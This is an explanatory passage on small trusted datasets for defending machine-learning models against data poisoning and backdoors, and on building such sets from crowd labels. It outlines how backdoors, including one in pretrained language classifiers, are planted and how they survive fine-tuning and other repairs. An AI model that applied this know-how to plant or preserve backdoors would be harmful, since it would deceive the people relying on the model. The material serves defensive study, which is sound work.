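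Robust ways of combining updates, such as taking the median, discard values that are out of line with the rest. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argue that these methods fail against careful attackers because the server has no client it can rely on as a reference. In their method the server keeps a small trusted set of its own, which they call the root dataset, and computes its own update g₀ from it in every round. Each client's update g_i then gets a trust score

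TS_i = max(0, c_i), where c_i = (g_i · g₀) / (‖g_i‖ ‖g₀‖).

The quantity c_i is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The server rescales every client's update to the length of g₀ and averages them with the trust scores as weights:

g = Σ TS_i (‖g₀‖ / ‖g_i‖) g_i / Σ TS_i.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and g₀ is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. An honest client sends (0, 2). One attacker sends (−6, −8), which points the opposite way from g₀, and another sends (100, 0) to dominate the average. Their trust scores are 0.8, 0 and 0.6. After rescaling, the honest update is (0, 1) and the second attacker's is (1, 0), so the combined update is (0.43, 0.57). A plain average would have been (31.3, −2). The second attacker still has some influence, but no more than if its update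 had been of ordinary size.

Cao and colleagues used a root dataset of 100 examples by default and made 20% of the clients malicious. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, where 100 clients held the training images. In the Trim attack, malicious clients choose updates to push the model in the wrong direction while getting past median-like rules. In the adaptive attack, they do the same with full knowledge of FLTrust. In the Scaling attack, they plant a backdoor and magnify their updates.

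| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Plain average | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: test error | 16% | 25% | 18% |
| Flipped labels: test error | 21% | 45% | 18% |
| Trim: test error | 81% | 75% | 20% |
| Adaptive: test error | 90% | 82% | 20% |
| Scaling: attack success rate | 100% | 96% | 2% |

Across six datasets, attacks designed to raise FLTrust's error never pushed it more than four percentage points above the error of plain averaging with no attack. On MNIST, FLTrust remained accurate when 60% of the clients were malicious, a level at which a median fails because the attackers are the majority.

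Such a small set can do this because it is used only to judge the clients' updates, and the model still learns from the clients' data. On a version of MNIST in which clients held different mixes of digits, a model trained on the root dataset alone had an error of 21%, against 5% for FLTrust. When Cao and colleagues also included the server's own update, which is computed from the root dataset, in the average with a trust score of 1, the error under the adaptive attack rose from 6% to 94%.

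The root dataset doesn't have to match the clients' data exactly. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a chosen fraction of it from one class and the rest evenly from the others. In a ten-class task, a fraction of 0.1 is unbiased, and higher fractions favour the chosen class more. They report that FLTrust works well as long as the root dataset does not differ too much from the overall data. If most of the root examples are images of the digit 1, however, the server's update will mainly improve recognition of that digit, and an honest client with many 7s may get a low trust score.

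They also prove an upper bound on how far the learned parameters end up from the best ones, for any number of malicious clients. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the root dataset, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples. The proof is little help in choosing n, because it assumes a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks lack, and because the bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For 100 examples and 100,000 parameters, the factor that depends on these two numbers is about 60, and the bound multiplies it by other constants.

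For some tasks, paid workers can realistically collect a root dataset. Cao and colleagues suggest hiring people to label digits, and cite Google's practice of having employees type on its keyboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction. In both cases, the provider can control where the inputs come from and who labels them.

### The sizes that defences assume

Han and colleagues list the trusted sets that several defences assume. The table adds FLTrust to their list and gives each set's size as a share of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. De-Pois, which needs the largest trusted set, trains generative networks on it to produce more examples and to imitate a model trained on clean data. It then uses the imitation to flag abnormal examples.

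| Defence | Use of the trusted set | Examples | Share of CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Trains a detector of altered pictures | 100 | 0.2% |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Adjusts the weights of training examples | 100 | 0.2% |
| FLTrust | Scores clients' updates | 100 | 0.2% |
| MNTD | Trains small models with and without backdoors | 1,000 | 2% |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger and repairs the model | 1,000 | 2% |
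| I-BAU | Repairs the model against the worst small change | 1,000 | 2% |
| De-Pois | Trains generative networks | 10,000 | 20% |

Researchers chose these sizes for their tests, and smaller sets might have worked. Of the methods listed, Han and colleagues report the effect of shrinking the set only for De-Pois. Its accuracy and its F1 score, which combines the share of poisons found with the share of flagged examples that are poisons, both fall from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the trusted share drops towards 0.5%, or 250 pictures. This decline is gradual, and a detector that scores 0.7 may still be worth running.

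For the methods in the first three rows, a trusted set of well under 1% of the training data can probably be enough against the attacks tested. This does not hold for repairing a backdoored model.

### A backdoor that survived 12,800 clean pictures

Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, built a backdoor that lets an attacker make a model assign any picture to any class. They tested it on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. An ordinary backdoor needs hundreds of poisoned pictures for its one target class, so building a separate one for each of the 1,000 classes would mean poisoning more than a tenth of the data. The universal backdoor succeeded 80.1% of the time, averaged over all the classes, with 2,000 poisoned pictures, or two per class.

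The attack needs few poisons because its triggers share parts. The attacker takes a publicly available classifier and finds the 30 features that best separate the classes. Each class gets a 30-bit code, with a bit set to 1 if the class scores above average on that feature. The trigger is a small grid of black and white squares in the top-left corner of the picture that encodes these bits. Huskies and wolves look alike, so their codes share most of their bits, and a model that learns the trigger for "wolf" also learns most of the trigger for "husky". In one test, 100 classes had a single poison each, and the attack success rate on them rose from almost zero to over 70% as poisons were added to the other 900 classes.

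Schneider and colleagues gave four defences 1% of the clean data, about 12,800 pictures, and stopped any defence that lowered the model's accuracy by more than two percentage points. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the clean pictures. Fine-Pruning removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean pictures, then fine-tunes the model. Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal features. The table shows the attack success rate after each defence.

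| Defence | 2,000 poisons | 5,000 poisons | 8,000 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 70.3% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Fine-Pruning | 73.5% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 70.1% | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 73.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

Fine-tuning on more clean data eventually removed the backdoor completely from the model trained with 2,000 poisons, but this took about 40% of the clean dataset, or 512,466 pictures. Few defenders could check that many by hand, and any who could would have less need for the untrusted data.

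Neural Cleanse looks for one class with an unusually small patch, but this attack gives every class a trigger, so none stands out. Fine-tuning has a more general weakness. Clean pictures contain no trigger, and the backdoored model already classifies most of them correctly, so training on them does little to change its response to the trigger directly. The backdoor fades only as a side effect of other changes to the parameters, and the limit on lost accuracy restricts how large those changes can be. Schneider and colleagues found that a looser limit let the defences weaken the backdoor further.

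The difficulty of removing these backdoors seems to lie partly in the dataset and the type of defence, not only in the shared code. Schneider and colleagues also built a cruder attack with an unrelated random trigger for each class. It needed 8,000 poisons to work, but it survived the four defences at least as well as the shared-code attack, with a success rate of 98% or more. They add that earlier work also found backdoors in ImageNet models hard to remove.

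Percentages also exaggerate the contrast with the smaller datasets. Neural Cleanse's usual 1,000 pictures are 100 per class on CIFAR-10. The 12,800 pictures in this study are about 13 per class, because ImageNet-1K has a hundred times as many classes. The 512,466 pictures that removed the backdoor are about 512 per class, roughly five times the CIFAR-10 figure. A defender who plans by percentage could have far too few examples of each class when there are many classes. A count per class is a better starting point, though one experiment with one network can't establish how the requirement grows.

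The attack's triggers are visible, cover 3.8% of the picture, and mostly come with labels that contradict what the picture shows, so someone who inspected the poisoned pictures would have a good chance of noticing. But there are only 2,000 of them among 1.28 million pictures, or about one in 640, so a small random check would miss nearly all of them.

### Choosing between repaired models

A trusted set can be much smaller if it only has to pick one model out of a few. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, consider a defender who has downloaded two or more models of the same design, any of which may have a backdoor. They treat a backdoor as a shortcut that runs through particular parts of a network, and expect two attackers' shortcuts to run through different parts. Building a new model with some parts from one model and the rest from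 the other should therefore break both shortcuts.

A program searches for a pattern of swaps in which connected parts come from different models as often as possible. This search uses no data at all. With two models, A and B, the pattern can be applied in two ways, depending on which model fills which slots, so there are two candidates. The trusted set decides between them:

1. For each class, the program adjusts an artificial input until a model assigns it to that class, and records the features that the model computes for it.
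2. It compares these with the features of clean examples from the other classes. The class with the largest gap is the suspected target.
3. It picks the candidate whose features on clean examples are furthest from the suspicious ones.

Li and colleagues used 50 clean examples per class and found that 20 per class still led to candidates with low attack success rates. On SST-2, which has two classes, that smaller set is 40 sentences. Their text models were pretrained language models, such as RoBERTa-large, trained to classify text.

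When the two models had different backdoors, each had an attack success rate of at least 96% before switching. Switching reduced the average rate to between 22% and 40% for the three pairs on SST-2, while averaging the two models' parameters reduced it to between 32% and 62%. When one model was clean and the other backdoored, the rate was 12% with switching and 39% with averaging. Accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed at about 96%. These are large reductions for a method that used 100 checked sentences, but a backdoor that works 40% of the time is still useful to an attacker.

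Besides the small trusted set, the defender needs a second model of the same design, trained for a related task. These results don't show how large the set must be for a language model that writes free text, because "20 examples per class" has no direct equivalent there.

### More data or cleaner data

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* compares a small clean set with a large filtered one. The filter uses CLIP, a public model trained on pictures and their captions, which scores how well a class name fits a picture. It computes the loss on each example's given label, −log p(y | x), under both CLIP and a model trained briefly on the poisoned data. A high loss under CLIP suggests a wrong label. An unusually low loss under the briefly trained model suggests a clean-label backdoor, because a trigger makes the label easy to learn. The filter keeps examples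 that are in neither the highest 20% of losses under CLIP nor the lowest 20% under the briefly trained model.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers tested four repair methods, once with a known-clean 5% of the training data (2,500 pictures) and once with the filtered subset, about 70% of the poisoned dataset (35,000 pictures). Mode Connectivity Repair (MCR) uses clean data to move the parameters towards those of a clean model, and Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes the neurons that react most to small disturbances. "Classic" attacks use one fixed trigger, while "dynamic" ones mostly vary it from picture to picture. The figures are the attack success rates after repair.

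| Defence | Classic: 2,500 clean | Classic: filtered | Dynamic: 2,500 clean | Dynamic: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 21.7% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 25.2% |
| MCR | 51.1% | 1.4% | 47.9% | 24.3% |
| I-BAU | 16.5% | 25.7% | 30.3% | 6.2% |
| ANP | 21.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

The filtered subset did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The researchers think its size is the reason, which is plausible, since it was 14 times as large. I-BAU's worse result against classic attacks suggests that more data doesn't always make up for less certainty that the data is clean. Size and purity changed together in this test, so it can't show how little of either a defence could work with.

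The left-hand columns show results with 2,500 clean pictures, well above the 1,000 that Han and colleagues list for I-BAU. Attacks still succeeded 17% of the time against I-BAU, averaged over all the attack types. Against Fine-Pruning, the average was 32%, and clean-label attacks succeeded 58% of the time. A defence therefore often fails to remove a backdoor even when its trusted set is of the usual size and uncontaminated.

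The filter relies on CLIP instead of a trusted set of examples. The full defence, which also uses CLIP to retrain the model, failed completely against one attack on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers that CLIP classifies with only 13.4% accuracy.

### SAGE: comparing data with known poisons

Han and colleagues propose a method, SAGE, that needs far fewer verified examples because it includes some that are known to be poisoned. On CIFAR-10 it needs 22, with two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. The known poisons narrow the search, because a defender who has only clean examples must treat everything unusual as suspect.

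A large network trained on only 22 pictures would overfit, so Han and colleagues train SAGE's feature network on CIFAR-100 instead. The network learns to place pictures of the same class close together. In each training step, it predicts the classes of some pictures using only their similarity to others whose classes it is given. Han and colleagues then freeze the network, which turns each picture into 256 numbers. Training takes about half an hour, and screening 50,000 pictures takes four minutes.

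To screen an untrusted picture i, SAGE takes a weighted vote among the verified examples:

ĝ_i = Σ exp(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ exp(τ s_ij), summed over the verified examples j.

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between the two pictures' features, g_j is 1 for a known poison and 0 for a clean example, and τ sets how much more the most similar examples count in the vote. SAGE removes the picture if ĝ_i is at least 0.5.

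The 20 clean examples outnumber the two poisons by ten to one, so SAGE removes a picture only if it resembles the poisons considerably more than the clean examples. If the picture were equally similar to every clean example and equally similar to both poisons, its similarity to the poisons would have to exceed its similarity to the clean examples by ln(10)/τ. Han and colleagues report two values of τ, about 13 and about 3.5, under what appear to be the same settings. The required difference is 0.18 with the first and 0.65 with the second, so anyone reproducing the method needs to know which is right.

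Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 against seven clean-label attacks, each with about 500 poisons, or 1% of the training data. Three are "triggerless" attacks, meant to make the model misclassify one particular picture. Feature collision places the poisons close to that picture in feature space, and bullseye polytope places them around it. Gradient matching designs poisons that affect training much as mislabelling the picture would. The other four are backdoor attacks: Narcissus, which optimises its trigger, and three versions of Wicked Oddities, which use known triggers and choose which pictures to poison.

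| Attack | Success rate without a defence | Success rate with SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15–35% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 95–100% | 0% |
| Gradient matching | 75–100% | 0–5% |
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% |

The ranges for triggerless attacks cover three strengths of alteration, with 20 poisoned datasets for each, so a 5% success rate means one attack succeeded. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in every triggerless setting. It removed between 769 and 995 pictures in total, at most 2% of the dataset. In one gradient-matching test, the attack had the same 5% success rate against SAGE and EPIC, a defence that uses no verified examples, but EPIC removed 20,174 pictures.

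SAGE's results against backdoor attacks are much weaker. Wicked-Blended still succeeds in nearly half of attempts. Three other defences achieved lower success rates than SAGE against Narcissus, though they reduced accuracy somewhat more. Only FLARE achieved a lower success rate than SAGE against the Wicked attacks, and its models classified only about half of the ordinary test pictures correctly. Han and colleagues count the poisons SAGE found in the triggerless attacks but not in the backdoor attacks, so it is unclear how many backdoor poisons got through.

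On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons. The success rate of the bullseye polytope attack still fell from 30% to 10%, perhaps because the attack needs most of its poisons to work. Two clean examples per class would add up to 400 verified images, so SAGE needs little trusted data only when there are few classes.

On CIFAR-10, the choice of clean examples had a large effect. With equal numbers from each class, SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean pictures in the test that varied the verified set. (The main results imply more, from 272 to 506.) With clean examples drawn at random, it wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200, and it needed about five known poisons instead of two to find a similar share of the remaining poisons. This is probably because the known poisons are slightly altered pictures of one class, say frogs, and so resemble every ordinary frog.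 Only a verified clean frog can outweigh them. A random draw of 20 pictures from ten equal classes has a 12% chance of including no frogs and a 27% chance of including just one.

Models trained on data filtered by SAGE were up to five percentage points less accurate than undefended ones, with the largest losses under gradient-matching attacks. Losing a few hundred clean pictures out of 50,000 can hardly explain that drop. Deep k-NN, another defence, removed only about 205 pictures in one of these tests, and accuracy fell just as far. A difference in how the researchers trained the defended and undefended models seems a more likely cause.

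Several of SAGE's assumptions remain untested, as Han and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They did not test the method with a poison among the supposedly clean examples, or against an attacker who deliberately makes the poisons unlike one another, which would undermine the assumption that two known poisons can represent the rest. The same problem could arise if two attackers had poisoned the same dataset and the defender knew of poisons from only one.

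The learned features may not suit other kinds of data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are drawn from the same large collection of tiny web pictures, so features transfer between them unusually easily. Han and colleagues expect worse results on medical images. The labelled pictures used to train the feature network are also a form of trusted data, but the count of 22 does not include them. Before SAGE can start, someone must find and confirm two poisons among 50,000 pictures.

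## How is a labelled set gathered from a crowd?

The team with 50,000 scraped pictures can pay strangers to do most of the labelling for its trusted set. It gives each picture to several of them and combines their answers. Suppose it wants 500 pictures in ten classes, with labels good enough for a method such as Gold Loss Correction.

Much of the research on crowd labels used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that paid people a few cents per task. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), the site closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Amazon's labelling service, SageMaker Ground Truth, lost access to the site's workers on the same day. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the newer companies that recruit people for such work. Prolific publishes its prices and rules, so the cost of a batch of labels there is easy to estimate.

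### From a sample to raw labels

The team first chooses the pictures. To avoid missing a rare class, it draws 50 from each scraped label instead of 500 at random. This takes almost no extra work, but it over-represents rare labels. Suppose 9,000 pictures carry the label "husky" and 1,000 carry the label "wolf". A husky mislabelled "wolf" is then nine times as likely to enter the batch as a correctly labelled one, so a simple count will greatly exaggerate how often huskies are mislabelled "wolf". The team can correct for this later if it records how many pictures each label had.

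Written instructions define the classes, show examples and settle borderline cases, such as a husky–wolf cross or a picture with both animals in it. They prevent mistakes that many workers would make in the same way, which voting cannot correct. Preparing them takes the team a few hours, including a small pilot to find out which pictures confuse people. A yes-or-no question such as "Is this a husky?" is quicker to answer than a choice among ten classes, but a hurried worker may simply say yes and leave a wrong scraped label uncorrected.

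Instructions help only if workers read them. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* allows a comprehension test at the start if workers can reread the instructions and have at least two tries. Prolific also cites an experiment by Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik in which higher pay improved data quality, while extra instructions and warnings made no measurable difference. Prolific earns a percentage of what workers receive, so it has an interest in the finding about pay. Even so, the team should probably spend its effort on the borderline cases rather than on telling workers to be careful.

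Screening keeps out people who lack the skill or the language for the task. The team can recruit what Prolific's *Getting started* calls "AI Taskers", who have verified experience or have passed a skill test in areas such as image annotation. It can also set its own entry test and pay at least $0.14 to each person it turns away. Stricter screening slows recruitment and does not guarantee that the people who pass will make different mistakes from one another.

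Gold questions measure how accurate the remaining workers are. The team mixes in pictures whose labels it already knows, and workers can't tell them from the rest. Suppose each worker labels 100 pictures from the batch and 20 gold pictures. A worker who guesses among ten classes will get about two of the 20 right, so the test easily exposes guessers. It is much less useful for ranking competent workers. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the standard error of a score on 20 questions is nine percentage points. Even with 100 questions, a score of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 72% to 88%.

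Obvious gold pictures catch people who aren't looking, but only difficult ones reveal that a careful worker has misunderstood a class. Both kinds rely on workers not sharing the answers.

The team has to label the gold pictures itself and pay workers to label them again, including workers who fail. Under Prolific's *Who should I reject?*, a researcher may discard the data of anyone below an accuracy threshold but still owes them the full reward. A researcher can refuse payment for inattention only if the worker fails a formal attention check, or at least two in a study of five minutes or more. Each check must be either an explicit instruction ("select 'Green'") or a statement that nobody could sensibly agree with, so an ordinary gold picture of a husky does not qualify.

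Finally, the team gives each picture to several workers, so that one person's mistake does not become the label. Each extra label per picture costs about the same, but by the arithmetic of voting it removes fewer errors than the one before. Prolific's *What is the Task Builder tool?* describes a tool that displays uploaded images with a list of answers, so the team doesn't need to build a labelling website.

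### What majority voting achieves

Suppose there are two possible labels and n workers, with n odd. If each worker is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k workers are right. With three workers who are each right 80% of the time, either all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). The sum is 0.896.

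| Labels per picture | Majority is right | Wrong labels expected in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 100 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 52 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 29 |
| 7 | 96.7% | 17 |

Even with seven votes, about 3% of the labels in the trusted set are wrong. Having ten classes helps a little if wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine, because two mistaken workers then seldom agree. In that case, three votes with random tie-breaking are right 92.4% of the time. Real mistakes tend to concentrate on similar classes, so the two-class figure is often closer to the truth. Random tie-breaking is a poor choice for a trusted set anyway, because a tie is a sign that the picture needs another look.

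The calculation assumes that workers make errors independently. Suppose one picture in ten shows a husky in snow, and most workers take any grey dog in snow for a wolf. Workers label these pictures correctly only 35% of the time and the other pictures 85% of the time. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but seven votes now give 90.9% instead of 96.7%. More votes barely help, and accuracy settles at 90% with very many votes, because a large crowd labels almost every snowy husky "wolf". A high level of agreement hides these errors.

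In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project to mark names in text. Annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names, which raised their agreement without making them right. Adjusting agreement for chance doesn't solve this problem, and it can make good data look bad. If two workers each label 95% of a set of pictures "cat" and agree on 90% of the set, their adjusted agreement is slightly below zero.

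### Estimating each worker's errors

Majority voting gives careful and careless workers equal influence. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to weight them without knowing any true answers. They were addressing a medical problem, in which several doctors may record different facts about the same patient and there is no correct record to check against.

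The model has a confusion matrix θ⁽ʲ⁾ for each worker j. Its entry θ⁽ʲ⁾_kl is the probability that worker j chooses label l for a picture whose true class is k. The matrix C in Gold Loss Correction is of the same kind, but it covers the whole scrape. The model also includes ρ_k, the proportion of pictures that truly belong to class k. It assumes that the workers' answers are independent given a picture's true class.

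If the matrices and shares were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability that picture i belongs to class k:

q_i(k) ∝ ρ_k Π θ⁽ʲ⁾_{k, y_ij}, multiplied over the workers j who labelled picture i,

where y_ij is worker j's label, and dividing by the total over all classes makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the true classes were known, the matrices would follow from simple counting. Neither is known, so the method alternates between them:

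1. Start from the majority vote. Set q_i(k) to 1 for the winning class and 0 for the others.
2. Estimate the shares and matrices. ρ_k is the average of q_i(k) over all pictures, and θ⁽ʲ⁾_kl is the sum of q_i(k) over the pictures that worker j labelled l, divided by the sum over all the pictures that worker j labelled.
3. Use Bayes' rule with these estimates to recalculate every q_i(k).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

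Step 2 weights each picture by its current probability of belonging to a class. Suppose a worker has labelled four pictures whose current probabilities of being huskies are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and labelled only the first three "husky". The worker's estimated rate of correct husky labels is (1 + 0.9 + 0.6)/(1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.83. Alternating between the steps in this way is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure". No round makes the observed labels less likely under the model, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than those near it without being the best overall.

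A numerical example from Passonneau and Carpenter, recast here with animals, shows how the model's label can differ from the majority vote. Wolves make up 20% of the pictures and huskies 80%. Workers A and B label a picture "wolf", and worker C labels it "husky". The table gives the probability of each answer for each true class.

| True class | Share | A answers "wolf" | B answers "wolf" | C answers "husky" | Product |
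|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.00975 |
| Husky | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.0768 |

The probability of "husky" is 0.0768/(0.0768 + 0.00975), or 0.89, although two of the three workers chose "wolf". It is this high partly because huskies are more common. If the classes were equally common, the probability would still be 0.66, because A and B often call huskies wolves, while C rarely calls a wolf a husky.

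### Why gold questions still matter

The model can learn which workers are accurate, without any correct answers, from how often each pair of workers agrees. Suppose three other workers, D, E and F, label pictures in a task with two classes, and each worker is equally accurate on both classes. Let x be twice a worker's accuracy minus 1, so that x is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right. Two independent workers with values x₁ and x₂ agree on a fraction (1 + x₁x₂)/2 of the pictures.

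If D and E agree on 54.5% of pictures and each agrees with F on 62%, then x_D x_E = 0.09 and x_D x_F = x_E x_F = 0.24, so x_F² = 0.24 × 0.24/0.09 = 0.64. One solution is x_F = 0.8, which makes F right 90% of the time and D and E right 65% of the time. The other is x_F = −0.8, which makes F right 10% of the time and D and E right 35% of the time. Swapping every true label leaves all the agreement rates unchanged, so the labels alone aren't enough to choose between these solutions. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the solution in which most workers do better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter note that the model can't recover the truth if too many workers deliberately answer wrongly.

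Gold questions rule out the swapped solution. For each gold picture, the team sets q_i to 1 for the known class and keeps it there in every round, while the rest of the procedure stays the same. A few such pictures are enough, and more of them make the matrices more accurate.

Gold questions also help with shared misunderstandings, but only partly. Without them, the crowd's agreement about snowy huskies counts in the model as evidence that those pictures show wolves. If the gold pictures include a realistic proportion of snowy huskies, the matrices will at least show that workers often call huskies wolves. But each matrix has a single row for all huskies, so it can't identify the snowy ones. The team still has to find the cause and rewrite the instructions.

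### When the extra modelling helps

The Dawid–Skene model does best when workers differ a lot and each has labelled many pictures. Lefort, in *Data collection from a crowd*, simulated four workers who were always right and 16 who guessed, all labelling the same 100 pictures in two classes. Majority voting recovered 84% of the true labels, and Dawid–Skene recovered all of them. A guesser's confusion matrix has identical rows, so the guesser's votes cancel out of Bayes' rule.

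The Dawid–Skene model has too much to estimate when each worker gives few labels. The LabelMe set has 1,000 photographs of scenes in eight classes, with one to three labels each from a pool of 77 workers. The model estimates a matrix of error rates for each worker, and with eight classes each matrix has 56 independent entries. It must therefore estimate 4,312 numbers from at most 3,000 labels. *Peerannot* (2024), which presents a software library for crowd labels, reports that a network trained on the Dawid–Skene labels reached 81.1% accuracy on test pictures, compared with 85.6% when trained on majority votes.

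The team's batch has the same problem, because ten classes require 90 independent entries per worker and each worker supplies only 120 labels, including the gold questions. Majority voting or a simpler model that estimates one overall accuracy per worker would probably be safer here.

In 2018, Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama proposed clustering workers into a few groups that each share a confusion matrix, so the model has fewer numbers to estimate. *Peerannot* tested this method on simulated crowds of 30 workers, with ten labels for each of 200 pictures in five classes. When every worker had a separate matrix, Dawid–Skene recovered 89% of the labels, against 74% for majority voting. When 24 of the workers shared the matrices of the other six, Dawid–Skene fell to 75.5% and majority voting to 72%, while clustering reached 81.5%. These workers shared error rates but still answered independently,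 so the test was milder than one in which workers make the same mistake on the same pictures.

GLAD, a method from 2009, gives each worker an ability α and each picture an easiness β. It models the probability that the worker labels the picture correctly as 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). A blurred picture has a low β, so even good workers can disagree about it. However, β is always positive, so a worker with positive ability must be right more than half the time on every picture. GLAD therefore can't represent a picture of a husky in snow that 65% of competent workers mislabel.

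*CROWDLAB* (2022) combines the workers' votes with a trained classifier's predictions, which supply evidence from the picture when there are few votes. A team that builds a trusted set this way should not use a classifier trained on the scraped data, because the classifier's mistakes could enter the set meant to correct them.

### Reviewing the disagreements

After aggregation, a team member who knows the classes well reviews the disputed pictures, which removes many of the errors that voting leaves. With two classes and three independent workers who are each right 80% of the time, all three agree on 52% of the pictures, so the reviewer has to look at the other 240 of the 500. If the reviewer is always right, only about four errors remain, all in pictures that all three workers mislabelled. With seven labels per picture, the team can review only the 4–3 splits, about 72 pictures, and expect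 two or three errors to remain.

Reviewing only the pictures that labellers disagree on can't find errors that they all make. In the example with snowy huskies, accepting labels when all three votes agree would leave about 15 wrong labels instead of four, and most of them would be snowy huskies. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the unanimous pictures. With 15 errors among the roughly 294 unanimous pictures, a sample of 50 has a better than 90% chance of including at least one. If the reviewer finds one, they should search for similar pictures.

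Discarding disputed pictures takes less work than reviewing them. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) describes both practices. For one widely cited dataset, an author checked the crowd's labels and could correct them, while several editions of a well-known challenge on textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) left out examples on which annotators disagreed. Discarding leaves a trusted set with only the easy pictures. The scraped labels are probably more accurate for easy pictures too, so a correction based on the trusted set will underestimate the noise in the rest of the data.

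The team should keep the individual votes even after choosing a label. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) trained networks on the proportion of workers who chose each class instead of on a single label. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary test pictures and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set chosen to be less like the training data.

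### CIFAR-10H, an unusually clean example

For that experiment, Peterson and colleagues built CIFAR-10H, one of the best-documented crowd-labelled sets. They recruited 2,571 workers through Mechanical Turk to label the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. After a training phase, each worker sorted 200 pictures, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture. The researchers varied the positions of the labels between workers so that a habit of clicking in one place would not favour one class. An obvious picture appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers removed the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these checks. The other 2,557 supplied 511,400 labels, with an average of 51 and a minimum of 47 per picture.

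Lefort reports that every aggregation rule tested on these labels recovered more than 99.2% of CIFAR-10's reference labels, and calls the dataset "too clean". The reference labels came from a separate process in which paid students removed wrong pictures from web search results and CIFAR-10's creators then checked every label. Recovering more than 99.2% of them leaves fewer than 80 mismatches in 10,000 pictures, and some of those mismatches may be errors in the reference labels.

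This is a poor guide to what the team can expect from three or seven labels. With about 50 votes, a simple majority corrects almost all independent mistakes, which leaves more elaborate methods nothing to improve. The classes are also familiar things such as cats, ships and frogs. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its tiny, blurred pictures would produce some disagreement, but *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) reports that more than 80% of the pictures have a unanimous label. *CROWDLAB* describes agreement in the full dataset as unrealistically high, and uses a harder subset of the labels as its main benchmark.

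The rules give different results on Bluebirds, a set of photographs of similar-looking birds. Lefort reports a recovery rate of 75% for majority voting, 89% for Dawid–Skene and 72% for GLAD. The choice of rule therefore matters most on tasks like this one, about which CIFAR-10H provides the least information.

Easy pictures are only part of the explanation. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) presents CIFAR-10N, with three crowd labels for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. The pictures are of the same kind as CIFAR-10H's and in the same ten classes, but all three workers agreed on only 60.27% of them. If every picture were equally hard and unanimous mistakes were rare, that would mean each worker was right about 84% of the time, close to the 80% in the voting example. The difference from CIFAR-10H probably lies in the workers or in how the researchers set up the task.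 Because a crowd can be inaccurate even on easy pictures, a team has good reason to include gold questions.

### What 500 pictures cost

In CIFAR-10H, a session of 200 pictures took 15 minutes on average, or 4.5 seconds per picture, and paid $1.50. That is $6 an hour, below the current minimum of $8 in Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, which recommends at least $12. Prolific adds a fee of 42.857% for companies and 33.3% for universities and non-profits. MobLab, a smaller platform, has the same minimum and recommends at least $10, according to its *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated*.

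The table shows what the batch would cost a company that pays workers $12 an hour. Each worker spends two minutes on the instructions, then labels 100 pictures from the batch and 20 gold pictures, taking 4.5 seconds per picture.

| | Three labels per picture | Seven labels per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the batch | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Workers | 15 | 35 |
| Pay for labelling the batch | $22.50 | $52.50 |
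| Pay for gold questions | $4.50 | $10.50 |
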